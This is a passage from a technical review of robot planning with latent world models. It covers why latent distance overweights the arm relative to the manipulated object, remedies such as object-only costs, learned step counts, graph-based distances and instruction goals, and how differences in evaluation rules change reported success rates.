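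Picking up objects was a harder test. The agent earned the mask reward only when the object appeared between the gripper's fingers, and it earned further rewards for touching and lifting the object. In nine of eleven training runs, the policy succeeded more than 90% of the time. When the agent was given the object's coordinates and a distance reward instead, only two of eleven runs reached that success rate. In the failed runs, the agent hovered near the object without grasping it, since the distance reward gave it no incentive to line up the fingers.

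A physical robot arm learned to reach objects in 60,000 steps when its reward depended on a detector called Detic, but failed to reach them with another detector, Grounding DINO. Grounding DINO often detected the target where it wasn't, and Shahriar and colleagues report that the agent tried to exploit these false detections for reward. These are false matches that involve no latent distance, and they are the kind of false positive that Lin and colleagues had warned about.

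Yet Grounding DINO worked well on a different robot, which came within 15 cm of the target in 92–96% of trials. That robot's policy was trained in simulation with perfect masks and used the detector only after training. The cameras and objects also differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, detector errors plausibly do more harm during training, when an agent can learn to seek them out.

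### Why masking frozen features does little

The simplest way to fix a planner like DINO-WM when a mask is available would be to keep its frozen encoder and compare only the patches that show the object. *DOCK* tests several versions of this on the same 21 kitchen placement tasks, with perfect predictions and the arm hidden or visible.

| DINOv3 patches in the cost | Rank correlation with the object's distance to its goal, arm hidden | Tasks solved, arm hidden | Tasks solved, arm visible |
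|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.045 | 8 | 3 |
| Where the object should be | −0.002 | 8 | 2 |
| Where the object is | −0.078 | 2 | 3 |
| Both places | −0.011 | 3 | 1 |

The flat region in the earlier pixel example suggests why. A mask removes the arm's influence, but until the object overlaps its goal position, each masked comparison is between the object and bare background, however far apart the two positions are. Until then, the comparison gives the planner no direction in which to move the object.

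A better method averages the features of the patches that show the object in each image, wherever it is, then compares the two averages. This raised the correlation to 0.346, but the planner solved only nine tasks with the arm hidden and five with it visible. A cup's features mostly describe the cup itself and only partly its location.

### DOCK: learning distance from the gripper's motion

Liu and Ding keep that average, which they call the object token, and train a network to estimate distance from it. A firmly held object moves with the gripper, and the robot can calculate the gripper's position from its joint angles. The robot can therefore measure how far it has carried the object without anyone labelling images.

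1. The simulated robot carries objects around the kitchens along 9,951 paths.
2. For two frames i and j on the same path, the gripper's displacement dᵢⱼ serves as the object's displacement.
3. The encoder turns each frame into an object token z.
4. A small network f turns each token into three coordinates. Training pushes f(zⱼ) − f(zᵢ) towards dᵢⱼ / 10 cm. If the gripper moved 20 cm to the right, the coordinates should differ by 2 in that direction.
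5. A predictor learns to forecast the next token from the robot's actions. Both training losses also adjust the last eight layers of the encoder.

The planning cost is the estimated distance between the object's current and goal positions:

c = 10 cm × ‖f(z) − f(z_g)‖

Unlike the masked patch costs, this can fall steadily as the object approaches, even when the two positions don't overlap.

The planner made six decisions per task and succeeded if the object ended within 15 cm of its goal.

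| Cost | Tasks solved, arm hidden | Mean final distance | Tasks solved, arm visible | Mean final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All DINOv3 patches | 8 of 21 | 41.2 cm | 3 of 21 | 48.7 cm |
| Frozen DINOv3 object token | 9 | 30.0 cm | 5 | 46.5 cm |
| Distance between mask centres | 9 | 19.4 cm | 8 | 23.2 cm |
| Mask centres and size | 10 | 17.9 cm | 7 | 26.9 cm |
| DOCK with DINOv3 | 15 | 15.5 cm | 12 | 20.7 cm |
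| DOCK with V-JEPA 2 | 15 | 16.1 cm | 9 | 24.0 cm |
| True distance (oracle) | 15 | 12.6 cm | 15 | 12.6 cm |

With the arm hidden, DOCK solved as many tasks as the oracle. The oracle also failed five of the six tasks that DOCK failed, so the cost probably didn't cause those failures. In the sixth, the object was hidden in the goal image.

The trained distance accounts for most of the improvement. When Liu and Ding left DINOv3 frozen and trained only the small network and the predictor, the planner still solved 14 tasks with the arm hidden. Adjusting the encoder helped more when the arm was visible, raising the number of solved tasks from 8 to 12. With V-JEPA 2, that number stayed at 9.

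These results are far from showing that DOCK works on a physical robot. The simulator predicted every outcome, so the experiment tests the cost but not DOCK's own predictor. The simulator also supplied the object masks and drew the training images without the arm so that the encoder couldn't infer the object's position from the arm's pose. Before accepting a pair of frames, Liu and Ding checked that the object's true displacement agreed with the gripper's. The labels need no human annotation, but a physical robot would have to do without this check or replace it.

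Each version of the model also comes from a single training run, and performance fell in new kitchens. On ten tasks with unfamiliar objects, DOCK's variants solved two to six with the arm hidden, while the best frozen-feature cost solved four. With the arm visible, DOCK's variants solved one to three, and the frozen-feature costs solved at most one. DOCK still ranked plans much better than frozen features did, but this didn't reliably lead to more finished tasks.

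### Encoders trained to predict actions

DOCK uses the robot's motion to measure how far the object moved. Another approach uses the robot's motion to determine what information the encoder keeps. It trains the encoder so that a second network can infer, from the embeddings of two images, which action the robot took between them. The encoder should then discard flickering lamps and passing people, because they don't help identify the robot's action.

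It can discard the object too. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, analysed this kind of training. It maximises

I(A; Z′ | Z) = H(A | Z) − H(A | Z, Z′)

where A is the action, Z and Z′ are the embeddings before and after, and H measures uncertainty. The quantity is large when seeing the second embedding removes most of the uncertainty about the action.

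Suppose each "left" action moves the arm 2 cm to the left. The arm's position before and after already identifies the action, so an encoder that records only the arm gets the best possible score, even though it omits the puck. If the arm is in the same place, its embedding is the same whether the puck is at its target or across the table.

Rakelly and colleagues used a counterexample to prove that an encoder can score perfectly on its training objective and still lose information needed to choose the right action. The encoder gives two states the same embedding, but reaching the reward requires a different action in each, so no policy that relies on the embedding can choose correctly in both. Training the embedding to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't help if that reward is the same in both states. Although the objective permits this loss of information, a particular network may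 still encode the object.

They also proved that, if the data cover every state and optimisation is perfect, predicting the next embedding from the current one and the action preserves enough information for any reward based on the state. Ren and colleagues' encoder dropped the object under one predictive loss, but this is consistent with the proof because that encoder had too few dimensions to represent everything.

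### Who decides which object matters?

An object-only cost needs something to choose the object, and each method does this differently.

| Method | How it chooses | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ROLL | Anything that is neither robot nor known background | A mug left on the table becomes part of the goal |
| SMORL | Every object in the goal image, in turn | The robot may spend time on objects the user doesn't care about |
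| WorldDP | Every object in turn, or the one whose slot differs most between the start and goal images | A change in lighting or a hidden object could produce the largest difference |
| Mask goals | The user's chosen target, found by a detector | The detector may mark the wrong thing |
| DOCK | A mask supplied by the simulator | On a real robot, a person or another program has to choose |

WorldDP's rule of picking the largest difference comes closest to inferring the user's intention from the images, but it applies only to tasks in which one thing has changed. For other tasks, someone has to name the object or accept that every object is scored. A short instruction such as "move the red cup" would identify the object, but the system would then rely on a detector to find the cup.

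### Hidden objects and goals that include the arm

If the object isn't visible in the goal image, DOCK has no goal position to compare with, so the robot stays still and the attempt counts as a failure. I think this is the right choice, because the user can see that the robot hasn't moved and take another photo. During planning, DOCK heavily penalizes any outcome in which the object is hidden. This discourages the planner from improving its score by covering the object, but it could also rule out a good plan in which the arm briefly blocks the camera.

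Removing the arm causes a different problem when its pose is part of the task. Push-T requires the pusher to finish near its position in the goal image, and an object-only cost can't tell whether it has. The same goes for a user who wants the gripper parked away from the table after a delivery. Slots offer a way round this, because a planner can give the arm's slot its own weight:

C = w_arm · ‖difference in the arm's slot‖² + w_obj · ‖difference in the object's slot‖²

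Nam and colleagues in effect weight the object and the arm equally, while Goswami and colleagues give the arm zero weight. A user could choose an arm weight between these two, or raise it only after the object is in place.

An object-only cost also gives no guidance before the robot touches the object. DOCK's tasks avoid this problem because the robot is already holding the object when planning starts. Goswami and colleagues added a second cost for tasks in which the robot had to pick up cubes before placing them. This cost rewards plans predicted to bring the robot into contact with the right object, and success fell sharply when they removed it.

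## Learned measures of progress, nearer goals and clearer goals

Other remedies still compare whole images instead of singling out an object, but they change either how the agent measures progress towards the goal or which goal it receives.

### Counting steps instead of comparing images

The number of steps the agent still needs to reach the goal is a natural replacement for latent distance. Recordings provide the training labels without manual annotation, because two frames from the same recording are a known number of steps apart.

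In 2020, Stephen Tian and colleagues used this idea in MBOLD, a planner that predicts future images and scores them with a learned "functional distance". They trained the distance with Q-learning on recorded data, which let them combine parts of different recordings to estimate the distance along a route that no single recording covered.

Goal-Aware Prediction, which Suraj Nair and colleagues introduced the same year, trains a model to predict the difference between the future scene and the goal image. Anything already in place drops out of that difference, which leaves the model more capacity for what has to change. But an arm away from its goal pose is still part of the difference.

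In 2021, Russell Mendonca and colleagues, who created LEXA, compared two rewards: the angle between the current and goal latents, and a learned estimate of the number of steps between them. The step estimate did better on tasks with objects, while the angle did better when the goal was a body pose. The LEXA agent that Ferraro and colleagues later saw matching the arm used the angle.

By 2021 there was some reason to hope that counting steps would help with both distant goals and neglected objects. Later work supports this much better for distant goals than for neglected objects.

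### New costs for a frozen model

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh left LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor unchanged and replaced only the planner's cost function on TwoRoom. One new cost function decodes the dot's position from each embedding with a linear readout and measures the straight-line distance between the two positions. The other is a small network that estimates how many steps apart two embeddings are. Singh trained it on pairs of frames from the same recording, without any position data.

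| Cost, with goals 100 steps ahead | Singh's weights | Original authors' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 98% | 34% |

With Singh's weights and the learned cost, the agent also reached 98% of goals 25 steps ahead, so success no longer depended on distance. It still reached 92% of the 100-step goals when Singh cut their time limit from 150 steps to 50.

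The learned cost follows straight-line distance less closely than the decoded positions do, with a correlation of 0.82 against 0.99. Singh attributes its better planning to how it accounts for the wall. For pairs of positions equally far apart in a straight line, the learned cost was 24% higher when the wall separated them, while squared latent distance was 4% lower. Decoded positions don't reflect the wall. The explanation is plausible, but the results for the two costs differed by only five of 50 episodes.

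With the original authors' weights, the learned cost did worse than the linear one. The network had been trained on embeddings of real images, but a planner applies it to predicted embeddings, and this model's predictions are less accurate. The network's average error was 10.4 steps on real embeddings and 18.0 on predicted ones. Singh then trained the network on predicted embeddings too, which reduced the errors to 7.4 and 8.2 steps, respectively.

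The 34% in the table was measured after that repair, so the mismatch Singh measured can't be the whole explanation. The repair used predictions for recorded actions, whereas a planner tries thousands of other action sequences and keeps those with the lowest scores. It may find the predictions on which the network is most wrong. A linear readout is less likely to make large errors on unfamiliar embeddings.

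*Time-to-Goal* (2026) also adds a learned step count to a frozen LeWorldModel, but averages it over the last few predicted states instead of using only the final one. This should make a plan's score depend less on any single prediction.

A measure of progress can be learned from the order of frames, without a step count. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained a small adapter that transforms the embeddings before the planner compares them. They first collected successful runs from positions near each goal, where the original cost already worked. They then trained the adapter so that later frames in each run had a lower cost than earlier ones. They used the improved cost to collect runs from farther away and repeated the process.

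The adapter raised the success rate from 54% to 98% in a maze with a wall and a doorway, and from 82% to 96% in a U-shaped maze. When the goal was in the other room, successes rose from 6 to 24 out of 25 attempts.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos's method might not carry over to robot arms. It also learns from failed runs, ranking them by how closely their frames resemble frames from successful runs. If that resemblance depends mostly on the arm, the method could rank a failed run as nearly successful because the arm ended in the same pose as in a successful run.

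### Measuring distance through recorded frames

The Neighborhood Graph Cost (NGC), by You and colleagues, estimates distance without training another network. It relies on latent distance being accurate between nearby states.

1. Encode a random sample of training images. Each embedding becomes a node vᵢ in a graph.
2. Link two nodes if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The length of the link is the straight-line distance between them.
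3. Compute the shortest route Dᵢⱼ through the graph between every pair of nodes.
4. During planning, attach the predicted embedding q and the goal embedding g to their four nearest nodes each, and score the plan by

C(q, g) = min over i, j of ( ‖q − vᵢ‖ + Dᵢⱼ + ‖vⱼ − g‖ )

If q and g are close neighbours, the cost is the straight-line distance between them. Most of the computation happens before planning starts, so each search takes at most 7% longer than with latent distance.

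In the next table, the last column uses the simulator in place of the learned predictor, on a smaller set of goals.

| Task and steps to the goal | Latent distance | NGC | NGC, perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 75 | 27% | 95% | 100% |
| Reacher, 100 | 81% | 100% | not tested |
| Cube, 100 | 35% | 51% | 74% |
| Push-T, 100 | 13% | 28% | 36% |

NGC nearly solves the two tasks without objects. It also helps on the two with objects, but many failures remain even with perfect predictions. You et al. suggest that contact is the reason. A gripper closed around a cube can lift it and one a few millimetres away can't, but the two images look almost the same. If the encoder places these images close together, the graph treats the step between them as easy.

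### Why counting steps can leave the arm dominant

TEMPO, another learned temporal distance, has had a harder test. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) describes how it works. A small network F maps each embedding to a space where distance stands for time, and training minimises

L = E[ h(‖F(z_t) − F(z_t+k)‖, k/κ) ] + ½ · E[ max(0, 3 − ‖F(z_t) − F(z_t+k)‖) ]

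The first term covers frames up to 75 steps apart. The function h penalises any gap between the learned distance and k/κ, the number of steps converted to the network's units. The second term covers frames 75 to 200 steps apart and requires only that their learned distance be at least 3. The planner then minimises a weighted mix of the learned distance and the ordinary latent distance.

This addresses saturation because the first term requires the distance to grow with every step up to 75. Singh's learned cost also rose by 43% between 80 and 150 maze units, where latent distance is almost flat.

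But on the six Meta-World tasks with objects, TEMPO failed every time, as latent distance had. Sakib and colleagues ran this test with perfect predictions and attribute the failure to the time the arm spends travelling. TEMPO also lowered success from 96% to 42% at reaching past a wall, a task that involves only the arm.

An exact count of the remaining steps wouldn't have this problem. Suppose a robot has to open a drawer, and the goal image shows the drawer open with the hand a little in front of it. The step counts in this example are invented.

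| State | Steps really needed | What a network might estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand far away, drawer shut | 15 | 15 |
| Hand at the handle, drawer shut | 5 | 5 |
| Hand in its final pose, drawer shut | 10 | 1 or 2 |
| Hand in its final pose, drawer open | 0 | 0 |

A planner using the exact count moves the hand to the handle. The learned estimate is wrong in the third row because successful recordings may never show the hand in its final pose with the drawer still shut, so the network has no label for that state. The image looks much like the goal image, and frames that similar are usually only a step or two apart in the recordings, so the network's estimate is too low. A planner using that estimate moves the hand to its final pose and leaves the drawer shut.

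In TwoRoom, only the dot moves, so a network can predict elapsed time only from the dot's travel. In an arm task, the hand moves in nearly every frame and the object in few, so a network can predict elapsed time fairly well from the hand alone.

This may also explain why LEXA's step estimate helped with objects. LEXA kept practising and retraining, so it could learn from its own failures, including states in which the arm was in place but the object wasn't. Neither experiment tests that explanation, but another result from Sakib and colleagues fits it. Their cost function that switches from hand-to-object distance to object-to-goal distance reached its 68% average after they trained it on states the planner had visited.

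| Cost, with perfect predictions | Average over six object tasks | Reaching past a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 0% | 96% |
| TEMPO | 0% | 42% |
| Image-only cost that rewards reaching, then change | 6% | 67% |
| Switching cost, one round of training on planner states | 56% | 92% |
| Switching cost, two rounds | 68% | 83% |

The third row suggests that rewarding the approach first isn't enough on its own. The large gain came with training on the planner's own states, although the costs differ in other ways too. The average also leaves out large swings on individual tasks. Between the first and second rounds, success at pressing a button rose from 25% to 83%, while success at opening a drawer fell from 83% to 25%. Each figure is based on 12 episodes.

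One could instead remove the arm from the goal before counting steps. *ChronoSRL* (2026) reports a problem with this in simulated arm tasks where the goal is only the object's position. Early in training, the robot rarely moves the object, so a later frame used as a goal usually shows the object where it already is, and the number of steps to that goal is zero. Only 3–4% of the relabelled examples had a positive number of steps, compared with 9–34% in tasks where the agent itself travels.

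*ChronoSRL* suggests adding the gripper's position to the goal, which would show progress before the object moves. But the goal would then include the arm again, and the user would again have to decide how much its position should count.

### Nearer goals on recorded routes

A planner can also keep the original latent distance and aim at a target nearer than the final goal. Sakib and colleagues showed that this works when a demonstration of the same episode supplies a target 20 steps ahead. Their planner, Graph Anchors, looks for such targets in the world model's training recordings.

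It takes every fifth frame as a node. A one-way link joins each node to the next one in its recording. Two-way links join nodes from different recordings if their embeddings are very close, so a route can pass from one recording to another.

Each time the robot replans, the planner finds the nodes closest to the current image and the goal image and computes the shortest route between them. It then aims at the node a few links ahead, called the anchor. It scores each plan by its closest approach to the anchor, so the robot doesn't have to stop there. Once the goal is within a few links, the planner aims at the goal instead.

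Linking one recording to another is safe in a maze but risky when the task involves moving objects. On Push-T, a typical link shifts the block by 22 pixels without a push, which is more than the task's 20-pixel tolerance. The planner can therefore penalize these links.

If the planner counts each jump as 3 moves, a route with five recorded moves and two jumps has a length of 5 + 2 × 3 = 11, so the planner chooses a route of ten recorded moves instead. If each jump counted as one move, the route with jumps would have a length of only 7.

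This penalty accounted for most of the improvement on Push-T. With goals 150 steps ahead and an anchor three moves ahead, Sakib and colleagues measured 30% success without the penalty and 72% with it. As with the demonstration frames, an agent that matches the pusher along a recorded push also moves the block.

The researchers also compared Graph Anchors with their own versions of other planners. Anchored Planning follows the single recorded segment that best matches the current image and the goal.

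| Task and steps to the goal | LeWorldModel | NGC | Anchored Planning | Graph Anchors, six moves ahead, no charge | Graph Anchors, two moves ahead, charge of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 75 | 31% | 99% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| PointMaze-Medium, 200 | 13% | 100% | 80% | 85% | 94% |
| PointMaze-Large, 400 | 10% | 24% | 18% | 76% | 13% |
| Push-T, 150 | 5% | 11% | 65% | 30% | 71% |

NGC's result on Push-T shows that a distance can do well on a ranking test and still produce routes the robot can't follow. Its distance ranked the block's progress correctly for 72% of pairs, compared with 65% for the distance in Graph Anchors, but NGC solved far fewer tasks. About two-thirds of the links on its routes moved the block more than 15 pixels with no recorded push.

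No single setting of Graph Anchors works for every task. With the setting that solves Push-T, the agent reaches only 13% of the most distant goals in the large maze, so choosing a setting requires knowing in advance whether the task involves contact.

It also did less well on the cube task, the only one in this evaluation where a robot arm handles an object. Success rose from 19% to 39%, but Anchored Planning reached 53%. Sakib and colleagues examined 40 failures of the setting without a penalty and found that the robot never touched the cube in 15 of them. A recording can show where the hand should go, but an inaccurate prediction of contact can still make the grasp fail.

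Anchored Planning has an advantage in these comparisons because it receives the true number of steps to the goal. On Push-T, its success rate fell from 65% to 16% when Sakib and colleagues gave it half the true number, and to zero when they gave it three times the true number.

Locating the robot on the graph may also be a weak point for arm tasks. The planner finds the node closest to the current image using the same latent distance that underweights the object. It could choose a frame with the right arm pose but the wrong cube position, then follow a route that doesn't start from the actual state. Sakib and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

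### Goals given as object positions

In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026) let the user give target coordinates instead of showing the finished scene. Their robots observe the scene as a point cloud, a set of measured surface points, but the method would also apply to image embeddings.

They train a network m to turn the target coordinates c and the current embedding into a goal embedding. Training uses two frames k steps apart in the same recording and minimises

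‖m(c_t+k, z_t) − z_t+k‖²

For the cube task, c contains only the cube's position. The planner then uses the network's output in place of a goal observation's embedding.

This frees the user from choosing an arm pose, but the arm still affects the distance the planner measures, because the output is an embedding of the whole scene. When several arm poses are possible, training with a squared error leads the network to predict the average of their embeddings, which may not correspond to any real scene. The current embedding helps because it shows where the arm is now.

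On the cube task, target coordinates worked about as well as a full point cloud of the goal. With the better of two world models, success was 82–83% with coordinates and 84% with the point cloud. Without the current embedding, success with coordinates fell to 72–79%. Random actions solved 46%, so many of these goals were easy.

Leaving the arm pose out of the goal observation did not raise success, as it should have if the pose had caused many of the failures. This may be because the goals were close and the planner was still comparing whole scenes. Leaving the pose out means nobody has to arrange the scene and record it first, but the training data needs labels for the object's position.

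### Instructions as goals

An instruction such as "open the drawer" specifies only what matters. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions with goal images on the same planner, S-JEPA.

S-JEPA also replaces latent distance. It adds noise to the goal embedding, and its predictor tries to restore the original using the current view and a candidate sequence of actions. If those actions are likely to lead to the goal, the predictor restores it well and the plan gets a low cost. When the noise is strong enough to erase the goal completely, the predictor can only return the average predicted outcome, and the cost becomes ordinary latent distance.

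The same network generates a goal embedding from a text instruction and the current view. The planner then treats this embedding like that of a goal image.

| Cost and goal | CALVIN simulation, 1,011 attempts | Real robot arm, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance, goal image | 27% | 60 |
| S-JEPA's cost, goal image | 46% | 85 |
| S-JEPA's cost, instruction | 52% | 94 |

On the real arm, 25 of the 34 extra successes came from changing the cost and its predictor, and the other nine from replacing the image with an instruction. The arm's tasks were reaching, pushing, opening a drawer, pressing a button and picking something up.

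Hu and colleagues suggest that the picture specifies details the planner can't achieve within its planning horizon, whereas the embedding generated from the instruction represents a state that is reachable according to the model. The scoring probably also favors the generated embedding, because the simulation automatically checks whether the robot has completed the named task, and matching the picture's other details doesn't raise the score.

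The image was sometimes the better goal. Of the simulated attempts, 391 succeeded with both kinds of goal, 135 only with the instruction and 74 only with the image. Hu and colleagues don't report whether the failures with images ended with the arm in its goal position and the object untouched, so the gain from using instructions can't be attributed specifically to avoiding arm dominance.

S-JEPA can also add the costs of several goals, which could be used to combine a picture with an instruction. In the earlier pixel example, a misplaced puck added 10 to the cost and a misplaced arm added 50. The planner would therefore choose to deliver the puck only if an instruction to move it added more than 40 to the cost of leaving it.

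Adding the costs for several goals can lower success when the goals differ. When Hu and colleagues generated four goal embeddings from one instruction and added their costs, success in the simulation fell from 52% to 47%, because at high noise the sum pulls the planner towards the average of the four. Success rose to 55% when they treated the four as alternatives, so that a plan needed to match only one of them well.

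### When the goal's embedding hardly matters

Although better distances can help a lot, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, found that in simulated mazes, not every goal-reaching agent benefits from a goal embedding that encodes them.

They described each goal g by its distances from a fixed set of landmarks,

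φ(g) = [ d(a₁, g), …, d(a_K, g) ]

where d is the length of the shortest path and a₁ to a_K are the landmarks. They gave this code to a policy as its goal input, using learned distances in one version and exact ones in another. In a third version, they replaced the distances with random numbers that were fixed for each cell of the maze.

| Goal code for a four-legged robot in a large maze | Success |
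|---|---|
| Learned distances | 32.2% |
| Exact distances | 30.0% |
| Random numbers | 31.9% |

The random code gives each cell its own label, and that was enough even though the code doesn't encode which goals are near each other. Applying the same kind of random code to the agent's current position instead of the goal raised success to about 71%. These agents apparently had more trouble identifying their current position than their goal.

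The result depends on how the agents were rewarded. They received 0 on reaching the goal and −1 at every other step, based on their true position. The goal code specified the goal to the policy but wasn't used to check whether the agent had reached it. RIG uses the embedding for both. With random codes, RIG's reward would favour whichever cells happened to have codes similar to the goal's, and so would a planner that ranks outcomes by latent distance.

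The finding therefore doesn't count against using better distances as rewards or planning costs. It also varies across tasks. In nine comparisons of exact and learned distances, exact distances did better in two, learned distances did better in one, and six showed no clear difference. The largest gain, 19.5 percentage points, came with a method that uses no reward and learns to distinguish goals reached later in a recording from unrelated goals.

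The agents also received coordinates instead of images, so it was easy to give every goal a distinct code. With photographs and an encoder that doesn't capture the puck's position, the policy would have no information about where the user wanted the puck, even if the reward were based on the puck's true position.

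## How papers report latent distance and true success

Researchers judge most of these remedies by success rate, which depends partly on whether the arm's position counts, how close the object must come to its target, whether it has to stay there, and where the goal images come from. An agent that copies the arm's pose and ignores the object can score well or badly depending on these choices.

### What the main papers measure

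Two recent papers reran older planners under their own evaluation rules. *LiND-JEPA* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared LeWorldModel and DINO-WM with its own world model, which predicts part of the embedding with a linear rule and the rest with a neural network. *DOCK* includes V-JEPA 2-AC among its baselines.

| Test | Training signal | Headline metric | Does the arm count? | Threshold | When | Goal images |
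|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIG, simulation | Latent distance | Distance to goal | Yes | None | End | Sampled hand and object positions |
| RIG, physical pushing | Latent distance | Puck's distance to goal | No | None | End | Photos of the real table |
| ROLL | Latent distance for the object only | Object's distance or door's angle | No | None | End | Hand and object positions from separate ranges |
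| OGBench, cube task | Depends on the agent | Success rate | No | 4 cm | Any step | Full simulator states, including the robot's pose |
| LeWorldModel and DINO-WM on Push-T | Prediction error | Success rate | Yes, the pusher | 20 pixels | Any step | States up to 25 steps away |
| V-JEPA 2-AC in *DOCK* | Prediction error | Tasks solved | No | 15 cm | End | Frames from expert demonstrations |

The Push-T row combines the threshold from You and colleagues' tests with the any-step rule from Shen and colleagues.

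These headline metrics all measure true outcomes rather than latent distance, but they measure different outcomes. RIG's simulated score combines the arm with the object, so it can improve a lot even if the puck doesn't move. OGBench's cube criterion ignores the arm, although the arm appears in the goal image.

Success rates also depend on when success is measured. An attempt in which a cube slides through its target and off the other side succeeds if reaching the target at any step counts, but fails if only the final step counts. A longer time limit also gives an agent more chances to pass through the target by accident.

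### RIG's latent learning curve and measured puck error

Nair and colleagues had no puck coordinates while training the physical robot, so their learning curve for pushing plots the return from the latent-distance reward. The return rose steadily, but this is weak evidence that the robot learned to push the puck to its goal, because an agent that learned only to align its arm would also earn a higher return.

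The hand-measured puck error is stronger evidence. It averaged 4.5 cm for RIG and 14.9 cm for the pixel-error baseline, with standard deviations of 2.5 and 5.4 cm over 15 trials each. The difference is nearly seven times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Two more measurements would have made the result easier to interpret. The average error of an untouched puck would show whether the baseline moved the puck any closer to the goal. Measuring the puck's error at several points during training would show whether that error fell along with the latent distance or only later, after the arm's alignment had improved.

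### Goals from the same recording

Papers often take one frame of a recording as the start and a later frame as the goal. This guarantees that the goal is reachable, because the recorded actions lead there, but it can hide arm dominance.

For example, if the recorded hand pushes a puck to the right, an agent that only copies the hand's movement also moves the puck to its goal position. The evaluation counts this as a success even if the encoder gives the puck no weight.

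ROLL's simulated tasks break this link by sampling the hand and puck positions separately, so an agent can't get the puck to its goal just by matching the arm's pose. However, some combinations may be hard or impossible to reach. In the original DINO-WM tests, Zhou and colleagues sampled goal states at random, but on Push-T they chose only goals that could be reached within 25 steps.

Sakib and colleagues also tested "stitched" goals, where the start and the goal come from different recordings. Stitched goals aren't necessarily harder. In PointMaze-Medium, with the same 400-step limit, LeWorldModel reached 39% of stitched goals but only 13% of goals 200 steps ahead in the same recording, perhaps because many stitched goals were closer. These tests used mazes, so they can't show whether stitching exposes arm dominance.

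For a task with an object, evaluators could photograph the same object arrangement twice, with the arm in different places. If success depends heavily on which goal photo the agent receives, the arm's pose is affecting a task that is supposed to be about the object.

### Goals 25 steps ahead

LeWorldModel's standard test puts the goal 25 steps ahead, which is exactly its planning horizon, so a plan can end at the goal. Shen and colleagues ran this test with a limit of 50 steps, then moved the goal to 100 steps ahead and raised the limit to 200. The table shows success in the near test, then in the far one.

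| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM | LiND-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 95% → 16% | 79% → 11% | 93% → 11% |
| TwoRoom | 87% → 22% | 100% → 65% | 100% → 94% |
| Reacher | 80% → 73% | 71% → 96% | 82% → 100% |
| Cube | 68% → 58% | 76% → 65% | 92% → 73% |

LeWorldModel and DINO-WM score similarly in the near test, averaging 82.5% and 81.5%, but DINO-WM leads by 17 percentage points in the far test. A paper that reported only the near test would not show this difference.

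The far test has a longer step limit as well as more distant goals, so it isn't simply harder than the near test. Two of the three models did better on Reacher with distant goals, probably because they had four times as many steps to reach them. To isolate the effect of distance, evaluators would have to hold the limit fixed or report success at several limits for each distance.

The number of goal images matters as much as the distance. When Alrasheed and colleagues gave a planner with a five-step rollout an image of the completed task, it succeeded in 30% of episodes on 16 Meta-World tasks. Replacing that image with frames five steps ahead from an expert's run of the same episode raised success to 76%. The encoder, predictor and rollout length were the same, but the expert's frames showed the planner the route.

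V-JEPA 2-AC's physical pick-and-place test, which used three goal images, falls between these two cases. In *DOCK*, the same model started with the object already in the gripper and received a single goal image. Using its own predictor, it solved one of 21 simulated placement tasks when the arm was hidden and none when the arm was visible. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the simulated kitchens also look different from the real robot video used to train the model. But a success rate measured with three goal images shouldn't be treated as the success rate with one.

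### When random actions solve 43% of the cube task

Ignoring the arm is reasonable if the user cares only about the object, but it can make a test too easy. In Shen and colleagues' near test, random actions had a 43% success rate on the cube task. Many cubes probably started within 4 cm of their goals, as Bhosikar and colleagues found in their own tests.

Some successful attempts also left the cube near its target with the gripper open, although the goal image showed the gripper holding it. Shen and colleagues therefore reran the test with a stricter rule, which requires all of the following at the same step:

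- the cube is within 4 cm of its goal
- the gripper is within 3 cm of its position in the goal image
- the gripper's opening differs from the goal's by at most a tenth of its range
- the gripper holds the cube if, and only if, it does so in the goal image.

| Agent, with goals 25 steps ahead | Original rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 43% | 1% |
| LeWorldModel | 68% | 35% |
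| DINO-WM | 76% | 22% |
| LiND-JEPA | 92% | 64% |

DINO-WM beats LeWorldModel under the original rule and loses to it under the stricter one. Both rankings are valid, because the original rule measures whether the cube arrived and the stricter one measures whether the robot reproduced the pictured grasp. A paper can avoid choosing between the rules by reporting how often the object was in place, how often the arm was, and how often both were.

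A simple correction for easy starts is (s − b)/(1 − b), where s is the agent's success rate and b is the rate for random actions. Under the original rule, it gives 44% for LeWorldModel, 58% for DINO-WM and 86% for LiND-JEPA. A better solution is to leave out episodes in which the object starts close enough to count as a success.

### Costs that include true coordinates

A planner described as visual may also use measurements that aren't in the image. When proprioception (the agent's own position or joint measurements) is available, DINO-WM adds it to the image features, and the planner compares both with the goal.

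In PointMaze-Large, only the agent's coordinates matter, so including them in the planner's cost function solves the hardest part of the task for it. Sakib and colleagues report that DINO-WM reached 100% of the goals with coordinates in its cost function and 70% from images alone. The 100% result comes from only 20 pairs of starts and goals, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Graph Anchors reached 87% using only images, which is worse than DINO-WM with coordinates but better than DINO-WM without them.

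A real robot can read its joint angles, so using proprioception is fair in itself. But someone then has to supply the arm's coordinates at the goal as well as a photo, which is easy when the goal comes from a recording and awkward when a person arranges the table by hand.

With a robot arm, these coordinates could also make the arm dominate the latent distance even more, because they add another term that falls when the arm reaches its goal pose, while the object still contributes only through the image. Papers should therefore report results with and without the coordinates. Shen and colleagues removed the coordinates from DINO-WM before comparing it with models that use only images. DINO-WM then solved 79% of Push-T goals, compared with 90% in its original paper, although other settings differed too.

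### Measures that compare the two distances

Several measures show directly whether latent distance agrees with the true outcome. For outcome i, let ℓᵢ be its latent distance from the goal and dᵢ its true distance. An attempt succeeds when dᵢ < τ.

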